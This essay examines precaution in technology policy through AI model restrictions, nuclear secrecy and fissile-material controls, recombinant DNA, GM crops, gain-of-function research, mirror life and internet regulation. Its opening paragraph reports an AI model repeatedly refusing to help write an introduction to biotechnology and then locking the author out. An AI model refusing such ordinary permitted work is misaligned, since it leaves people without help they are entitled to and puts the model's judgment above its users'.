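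Much of the anger of 2026 fits this description better than Dworkin's. Forward Future's *The refusal nobody tests for* describes how Anthropic's model repeatedly refused to help its author write an introduction to biotechnology, then locked the author out. The author finished the work but resented that "somebody I've never met" had decided when it could continue. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his engineers when they had last used a creative tool that was "so editorially controlled" (Tolomia, 2026, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions*).

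Governments can also have the power to cut off access to a model. Ng writes that shortly after the release of Fable 5, the American government required a licence before any foreign national could use it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic disabled the model worldwide. Other countries saw how suddenly they could lose access, and Ng expects them to invest more in alternatives.

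A company has less power over its users if they can go elsewhere. A user refused by one chatbot loses little if another is equally good, and the best open-weight models are close behind the closed ones. Restrictions are a bigger problem for people whose work needs the very best model, and for anyone who doesn't know that the company has restricted them. Making the limit on Fable 5 visible was therefore an improvement, although it left the decision with Anthropic.

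Consent is harder to obtain. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that a few private firms are writing the rules of a new political system without asking citizens. The usual reply, that companies may decide what to sell and how to design it without a public vote, is convincing for an ordinary product such as a spreadsheet but less so for one that much of the economy depends on. Legislatures could require companies to publish their rules, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals from people they have banned. These measures would reduce domination without spreading dangerous abilities.

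So the complaint about domination is a reason to put checks on whoever decides, but only sometimes a reason to release the technology. Many people argue that openness itself limits concentrated power, but Konwinski rejects openness "at all costs" and proposes a well-funded research commons instead. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model also decides for people it never consulted, and they cannot appeal the decision.

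## What does nuclear policy show?

After the discovery of nuclear fission, scientists and governments tried to keep bomb-making knowledge secret, control the materials a bomb requires, and restrict power stations that use the same physics. Secrecy usually delayed the spread of knowledge by a few years at most. Controlling materials worked much better, although several countries evaded the controls. Caution about power stations has probably caused more deaths than it has prevented.

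### Szilard and Joliot

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his ideas unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

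In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. A neutron starts each split, so a chain reaction was possible only if splitting also released enough new neutrons to cause more splits. Szilard, by then in New York, asked the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

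On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, to warn him about bombs and say that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard, who had found the same thing, had sent their papers to a journal the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked it to delay printing. Fermi disliked the delay but said he would accept the majority's wish.

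Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them back, and physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark would circulate the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

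He had several reasons. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. Losing credit for discoveries could cost his team the money to develop nuclear power, and copies would probably reach Germany anyway. An inaccurate American news release had also led the French to think that the main facts were already public.

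On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

One group's decision had defeated a plan that most of the others supported, as in the unilateralist's curse. But Joliot-Curie was not reckless, because he thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart thinks he was right about the only design anyone had in mind at the time, which needed tons of natural uranium. The discoveries that made a practical bomb possible came a year later.

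### Why secrecy worked in 1940

Szilard continued to press for secrecy. In 1940 Fermi and a graduate student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he agreed after a senior colleague made the same request. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Because the figure was secret, the British dismissed carbon too.

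The government had declined to do anything, but that June another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which withheld the sensitive ones. Breit's scheme needed agreement only within the United States, where nearly all important physics papers went through one editor's office. The German conquest of France had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a leading laboratory in California, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

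Secrecy worked when few people held the information, one office could stop its publication, and almost everybody accepted that the danger was real. Even then, secrecy was incomplete, because researchers at Lawrence's laboratory had just published an important step towards plutonium without recognising its significance.

### Information that is born secret

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two, and news of Soviet spying strengthened the case for tight control. The final law restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it for power. Such information is secret from the moment somebody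 thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, so officials do not have to classify it and decide only whether to release it.

This was an extreme precautionary rule, but it did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in 1949. Britain tested its own in 1952, even though the law had cut it off from American cooperation.

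In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the secret "Nth Country Experiment" to test how much the remaining secrecy around nuclear weapons hindered their design. It asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. They worked apart from the laboratory's weapons designers and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reactions would give away a secret. After three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that one experienced designer told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

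The experiment probably understates how hard it would be for most countries to get a bomb. The physicists were in the top quarter of American doctoral graduates, could use the laboratory's computers, and did not have to build anything. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known. But the result is strong evidence that secrecy about basic design could not keep the bomb from a determined government for long. The National Security Archive still thinks design information deserves protection, but considers access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, the greater barrier.

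### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the U.S. government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, said that the information was already public and that citizens needed it to debate nuclear policy. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and develop one faster.

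Warren based his ruling on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, a later court could correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed publication, the result might be nuclear war, which nobody could undo. His reasoning resembles the economists' argument for keeping a choice open, although the delay prevented little. Newspapers soon published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The article appeared that November, about eight months after the ban. *The Secret That Exploded* notes that independent experts denied there was any "secret" in it.

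### Controlling the material

In March 1946 a panel proposed a way to control the bomb that did not rely on secrecy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the panel, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer advised it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* began from the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The panel observed that protection would be vastly more difficult if bombs could be made from clay or iron. Rich deposits of uranium occur only in special geological conditions, so an authority could hope to find and control them.

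The panel did not think inspectors could police countries that ran their own dangerous plants. It wanted an international agency to own the mines and production plants and license countries to do safer work. An unauthorised plant would then be suspicious simply because it existed.

Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan had failed by early 1947. Nobody knows whether it would have worked, because no government tried it.

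Seven years later the United States moved towards wider access. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), President Dwight Eisenhower predicted that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually gain the knowledge behind the bomb. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, though it became mainly an inspector and adviser rather than a supplier of uranium.

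In the same spirit, Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable by Schneider, records that American officials warned India in 1970 that peaceful purposes did not include explosives. India disagreed, and on 18 May 1974 it set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion", using plutonium from CIRUS. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), another collection from the National Security Archive, describes weak safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water.

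The failure was partly due to poor drafting and inspection. Canada and the United States supplied the equipment before they had a reliable way to check how it was used, and they had little power to take it back once the reactor was running. Canada cut off fuel and equipment after the test, but the Soviet Union stepped in as a supplier.

### Access in return for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea signed but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

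In 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today. South Africa also built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

The treaty explains at most part of the difference. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and some countries that could have built weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection instead. The others were more likely held back by the cost of producing fissile material, the risk that inspectors would notice, and the lack of a strong reason to want a bomb. The Livermore experiment makes ignorance an unlikely explanation.

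Researchers disagree about whether sharing civilian nuclear technology helped or hurt. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that even apparently harmless assistance, such as training scientists, makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, because such programmes attract monitoring and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. The two studies measure different things, since a country can receive assistance without running an energy programme. India's case fits Fuhrmann's finding, but Miller's explanation suggests why close inspection might have changed the outcome.

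The bargain is now under strain. SIPRI reports that in May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, and that the nuclear powers were modernising their weapons instead of giving them up.

### The cost of caution about nuclear power

A reactor accident can be terrible, but coal kills people every day even without accidents. In *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, Hannah Ritchie (2020) compared deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

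| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary widely. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in total, so 60,000 deaths, which is near the top of the range, would add about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour. That is still about a fortieth of coal's rate. But reactors are safe partly because regulators have been strict, so the table does not show that weaker rules would have been just as safe.

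Germany's decision to close its reactors is a clearer case of excessive caution. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut eight of its 17 reactors almost immediately, and the last three closed in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) used hourly data to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors that had closed by 2017 had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. It estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Even the largest estimates of what Germany saved through lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far smaller than this cost.

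The dollar figure depends on the value the economists put on a life, and the deaths are a statistical estimate. A defender of the phase-out could argue that it strengthened political support for wind and solar power. That would offset some of the harm, but Germany could have closed coal plants first.

The decision also fails Steel's consistency test. If some scientific evidence of a serious danger is enough reason to close a reactor, then the much stronger evidence that air pollution is harmful is enough reason not to replace it with coal.

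### Chips, weights and uranium

Several writers on AI policy want governments to treat advanced computer chips as they treat fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power to uranium. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and governments can detect them, count them and keep them from particular buyers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) draws on the same precedent to recommend tracking chips and keeping them from hostile actors. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

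The comparison works much better for chips than for a model's weights.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Yes, though owners can rent them out remotely | No |
| Can a user copy it? | No | No | Yes, for almost nothing |
| What needs it? | Every nuclear weapon | Training a leading model, and on a smaller scale running one | Running that model |

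A country that wanted to build the bomb the Livermore physicists designed would still have needed a reactor and processing plants to make the fissile material. Training is the equivalent step for a language model, and anyone who downloads the weights can skip it. Publishing weights is therefore like giving away a bomb design together with fissile material that people can duplicate. Export controls on chips may keep a country from training a dangerous model, but running one that somebody else has published takes far fewer chips.

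The analogy has limits even for chips. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects comparisons with atomic bombs because ordinary people own and use his company's products. Controls on chips therefore burden many more innocent buyers than controls on plutonium. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to give a model a particular ability. If that requirement halved every year, after ten years a developer would need only about a thousandth as many of the same chips. A limit that covers only the largest data centres today would then have to cover much smaller ones to stop developers from building a model with the same ability.

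In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object to non-proliferation as a goal for AI. They argue that governments could not enforce it, and that trying would concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failures could then affect everyone. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse. This is more promising against hackers, whose targets can repair their software, than against nuclear bombs, which no city can withstand. It is much less clear how well it would work against biological weapons.

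## What does biotechnology policy show?

Biologists and governments have tried several kinds of precaution since the 1970s, with mixed results. Precaution worked best when it was temporary, when the people running it understood the research, and when new evidence could lift it. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops lacked most of these features and lasted for decades. The current effort to prevent mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has made yet, is a good reason not to treat this pattern as a rule.

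### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The bacterium they used most was a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the fear that this common microbe might become a carrier of cancer. People also worried about creating bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

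In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous until somebody had assessed the hazards. The committee could not enforce this request, but researchers widely accepted it. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) records that they agreed to continue the research under stringent guidelines. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments altogether.

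The delay did little harm at the time. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledges that the technique had no practical applications yet, but predicts many.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it paid for. Scientists then tested the feared dangers and found that the laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. An experiment on mice also found that a virus's DNA was much less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The NIH began loosening the rules within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Insulin made with the technique went on sale in the United States in 1982, so the precautions evidently did not stop the industry from developing.

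Critics objected that the people who set the terms also wanted to do the experiments. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and that they had been making public policy in private.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents, including a structural engineer, a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, whether to allow them. The board heard both sides for months and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few more safeguards than the NIH required. People outside the field could evidently learn enough to make a sensible decision, and the laboratories' neighbours had more reason to trust it than one made at Asilomar.

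The danger turned out to be slight, so nobody knows how well the Asilomar precautions would have contained a serious one. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, later called the alarm a mistake. But the biologists could not have known in 1974 that the danger was slight, and they found out quickly because they kept doing the safer experiments.

The guidelines also based their rules on whether research used genetic engineering, although a natural virus can be more dangerous than a harmless bacterium with one added gene. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work.

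### Genetically modified crops

America and Europe took opposite approaches to genetically modified crops. In 1986 the American government decided to regulate them under existing laws, based on each product's characteristics rather than how it was made. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would generally presume foods from these crops to be as safe as other foods. The European Union passed a separate law in 1990 that required approval for every genetically modified organism. Opponents of the crops feared new allergies, the spread of added genes to wild plants, and the power of a few seed companies.

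In the late 1990s several European governments began blocking approvals of genetically modified crops. They wanted new rules on labelling and tracing ingredients, and the mad cow disease crisis had badly damaged public trust in food regulators. The EU approved no new such crop from October 1998 to May 2004, although its own scientific committees had found many of the proposed crops safe.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization, whose rules let a country restrict a product provisionally while scientific evidence is insufficient, provided it seeks more evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay. It also ruled against bans in six member states because they were not based on proper risk assessments. The bans could not be justified as provisional, because the EU's scientists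 had already found enough evidence to make such assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law.

A committee of the American National Academies reviewed two decades of evidence in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). It found no substantiated sign that food from these crops was worse for people's health than other food. It also found that heavy use of weedkillers on crops designed to tolerate them had bred resistant weeds, a major agricultural problem. The American approach therefore also caused harm, though not the harm to health that shoppers worried about most.

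Golden Rice is the best-known example of the harm delay can do. In 2000 the European plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to the World Health Organization, vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that a decade of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. Using the economics of irreversible decisions, it also estimated that waiting would have been rational only if the Indian government believed that approval carried costs of at least $199 million a year.

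That estimate assumes that the rice was ready early in the decade and that people would have grown and eaten it. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much. A far better version followed in 2005, but breeders then spent years trying to put the trait into local varieties without reducing the harvest. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and his colleague Dominic Glover blame the delay more on these difficulties than on activists or regulators. Even if regulation caused only a quarter of the loss, that would be about 350,000 years of life in one country.

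In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve commercial planting of golden rice. Three years later, a court revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views about safety. Requiring complete scientific agreement before a release is something close to the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticized, and it gives no weight to the harm to children who go without vitamin A.

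The EU loosened some of its rules in June 2026 by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026). Its highest court had decided in 2018 that plants made by newer methods, such as gene editing, fell under the old law. According to *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), a Lithuanian government notice, regulators will now treat a plant much like a conventional crop if its genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Plants with more extensive changes go into a second category with stricter requirements. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* adds that member states may ban cultivation of plants in the second category, that organic farmers may not use plants from either category, and that the rules will apply only after two years.

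Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* describes this as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by the method used to make them. The shift is incomplete because crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, although people have eaten them for about thirty years and scientists know much more about them than about the newer plants.

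### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 2011 research groups in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and what warning signs to look for. Critics feared that there would be a laboratory accident or that someone would repeat the work to do harm.

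In December a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted a year. The board wanted health officials to receive the full results privately, but no system existed for deciding who should get them. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers, the board approved one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. The journals had published both in full by June.

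There was little chance of keeping the results secret when the dispute started. By the time the board saw the papers, reviewers had read them and one researcher had described his results at a conference. A funder could have asked the same questions before anyone did the experiments.

In 2014, the United States paused new funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make flu and two other viruses more dangerous. The decision followed several accidents in government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. Officials used the pause to commission a study of the research's risks and benefits. In December 2017, they ended the pause and set up a panel to review such projects before funding them.

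The pause produced a procedure, but experts still disagreed about the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby had estimated that each year of such flu research in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, calculated a risk of less than once in 33 billion years for his own laboratory. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier knew his laboratory's precautions better than Lipsitch and Inglesby did, but he also had more to lose from a ban.

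In 2018 Canadian researchers published a paper on how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory. They hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help somebody recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Other journals had declined the paper, but *PLOS ONE* accepted it after its committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse, since publication required only one willing journal. Nobody is known to have misused the paper, but a few years without known misuse are weak evidence that publishing it was safe, because it would take only one skilled and malicious reader to cause harm.

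In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for gain-of-function research that might be dangerous and to write a new policy within 120 days, but they took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for research that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board will examine borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, and stopping privately funded research would require a new law.

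Earlier rules focused on lists of particular pathogens. This policy covers all pathogens, which closes gaps but leaves scientists to judge what might count as serious harm. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy, Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that stopping such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

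The 1974 moratorium was meant to last until Berg's colleagues had an assessment of the hazards. The tuberculosis projects suspended in 2025, by contrast, have to wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review board, however harmless the work is. Agencies were due to issue the guidance by mid-November 2026, and the policy comes up for review at least every four years.

### Mirror life

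Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life consistently uses only one form of its main building blocks. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In 2019 the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who had earlier urged caution about one of his own inventions, began studying whether such an organism would be dangerous. Ornes recounts in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt took his fears to another biosecurity expert, David Relman, in 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled too.

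In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria might evade both immune systems and the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria. The bacteria could then spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the group had at first been sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They recommend that nobody try to make a mirror organism and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

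They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because these could make useful medicines and cannot reproduce. People would therefore give up unusually little by not making mirror bacteria. Gardiner's defence of maximin required that people care little about what they give up by being cautious, which is not the case for most powerful technologies. Mirror bacteria seem to meet this condition, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

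The response to mirror life has been quick, given that Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, places the danger 10 to 30 years away. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, urges governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The American policy of July 2026 added mirror organisms to the research barred from federal funding. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

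In BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin disputes the danger, saying that the evidence for immune evasion is weak and that some existing antibiotics should work. He thinks drug-resistant germs are a greater threat. Perrin may be right about treating patients, but doctors cannot treat a whole ecosystem with antibiotics, and Adamala and colleagues base much of their case on the impossibility of protecting ecosystems. Scientists who agree about the danger still disagree about where research should stop. Some would allow work on complex parts of a mirror cell that might help to manufacture medicines, while others want to stop much earlier, so that one person going slightly past the limit would not put the world at risk.

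### Temporary for how long?

| Restriction | Who imposed it? | What could end it? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Biologists | An assessment of the hazards | About seven months |
| European freeze on crop approvals, 1998 | National governments | New laws on labelling and tracing | Over five years |
| American gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | The White House | A risk study and a review procedure | About three years |
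| American suspension, 2025 | The president | New guidance and a review board | More than a year |
| Proposed ban on creating mirror life, 2024 | Scientists proposed it | Compelling evidence of safety | No end date |

The case for temporary, expert-led precaution relies heavily on the first row, recombinant DNA. Scientists could safely test its dangers, and no patients were yet waiting for its products. The 2014 pause was also temporary and drew on plenty of expertise, but experts were as divided at the end as before, because the most direct way to measure the danger would have risked a pandemic.

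Expertise is not enough either. The residents of Cambridge made a good decision without much of it, while the biologists at Asilomar and Fouchier in Rotterdam were judging their own work. But European governments were wrong to override scientific committees that had less at stake. Experts seem most useful when they must explain themselves to someone who does not stand to gain.

Mirror life is the clearest exception to the preference for temporary measures. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules that adapt as the technology develops would give little protection, because there are few reliable early warnings and the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. It recommends that the United States renounce mirror life even if it suspects a rival of pursuing it, and work openly with China, since secrecy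 would encourage a race.

Policymakers can still revise a ban with no end date in response to evidence if scientists can gather that evidence without creating the danger. For example, researchers can study how immune systems react to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces, and some funders already offer grants for this. If the results showed that ordinary immune systems and ecosystems would cope well, the case for the ban would weaken.

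## What does internet policy show?

In the 1990s the American government let companies offer almost any service over the internet without asking permission, and shielded them from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Adam Thierer based his general case for permissionless innovation on the results of this policy. It probably did help the internet grow, though nobody can say by how much, and some of the harm from insecure products fell on people who had never bought one. The government was much stricter about encryption, but that restriction failed, and many supporters of open models now treat the failure as a precedent.

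### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

In 1991 a court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter, because the company had not reviewed it. Four years later another court held that a competitor, Prodigy, could be responsible for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Together, the rulings meant that a company's safest course was not to moderate at all.

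Congress removed this incentive in 1996. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat a website as the publisher of something that another person posted on it. The law's aims, listed in the U.S. Code, include removing obstacles to filtering tools and ensuring that prosecutors still enforce criminal laws against stalking and harassment. EFF's *Section 230* (2023), a summary by a digital rights group that defends the law, explains that it prevents most civil suits over other people's words but does not protect companies from, for example, federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

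The law left companies free to ignore complaints. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had no connection to the shirts. Zeran received many threatening calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that he could not sue AOL, even though he had told the company about the posts. The European Union adopted a narrower protection in 2000, which a company loses if it learns of illegal material and does not act promptly.

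The Clinton White House applied the permissive approach to online business in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997. It recommended that private companies lead, that industry regulate itself where possible, and that governments impose no new taxes or tariffs on internet trade. It argued that regulations would probably be out of date by the time they were enacted because technology was changing so fast. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997).

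The Framework allowed for government action against fraud and in support of competition, privacy and intellectual property, though in practice it left privacy mostly to industry. For electronic payments, it recommended monitoring experiments case by case, but said that the market might not be enough in the long run.

### Growth, and who paid for it

The Framework predicted that online commerce might be worth tens of billions of dollars by 2000. In 2024, American shoppers alone spent about $1.2 trillion online. Facebook and YouTube could hardly have grown as they did if they had been liable for every post, because users upload far more than any staff could check in advance.

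But this does not show that companies needed complete immunity. In 1998 Congress chose a copyright rule closer to Europe's, under which a website keeps its protection only if it removes infringing material when the owner complains. YouTube grew under that rule. American companies also had a huge home market and plenty of investors, and the government had helped finance the internet's early development, as the Framework acknowledges.

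The permissive approach worked worst for security. Manufacturers sold millions of internet-connected cameras and recorders with the same factory-set passwords. In 2016 three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that tried about 60 of these passwords on every device it could find and took control of any that accepted one. One of them then published the code, apparently to make it harder to trace. Within weeks somebody else used a version of it to cut off millions of people from Twitter, Netflix and other sites. Owners had little reason to complain because their cameras still worked, so manufacturers had little reason to improve them. Britain did not ban such passwords until 2024, although giving each device its own password costs very little.

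The harm from social media is harder to establish. Facebook reached American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006, and economists who compared the colleges found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But in 2023 a committee of the American National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, because by the time researchers wanted to compare teenagers with and without social media, few were without it. In December 2025, more than 20 years after Facebook began, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms.

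### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

Economists have tried to measure the losses from stricter internet regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became successful fell nearly as much. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps, not counting any privacy benefits.

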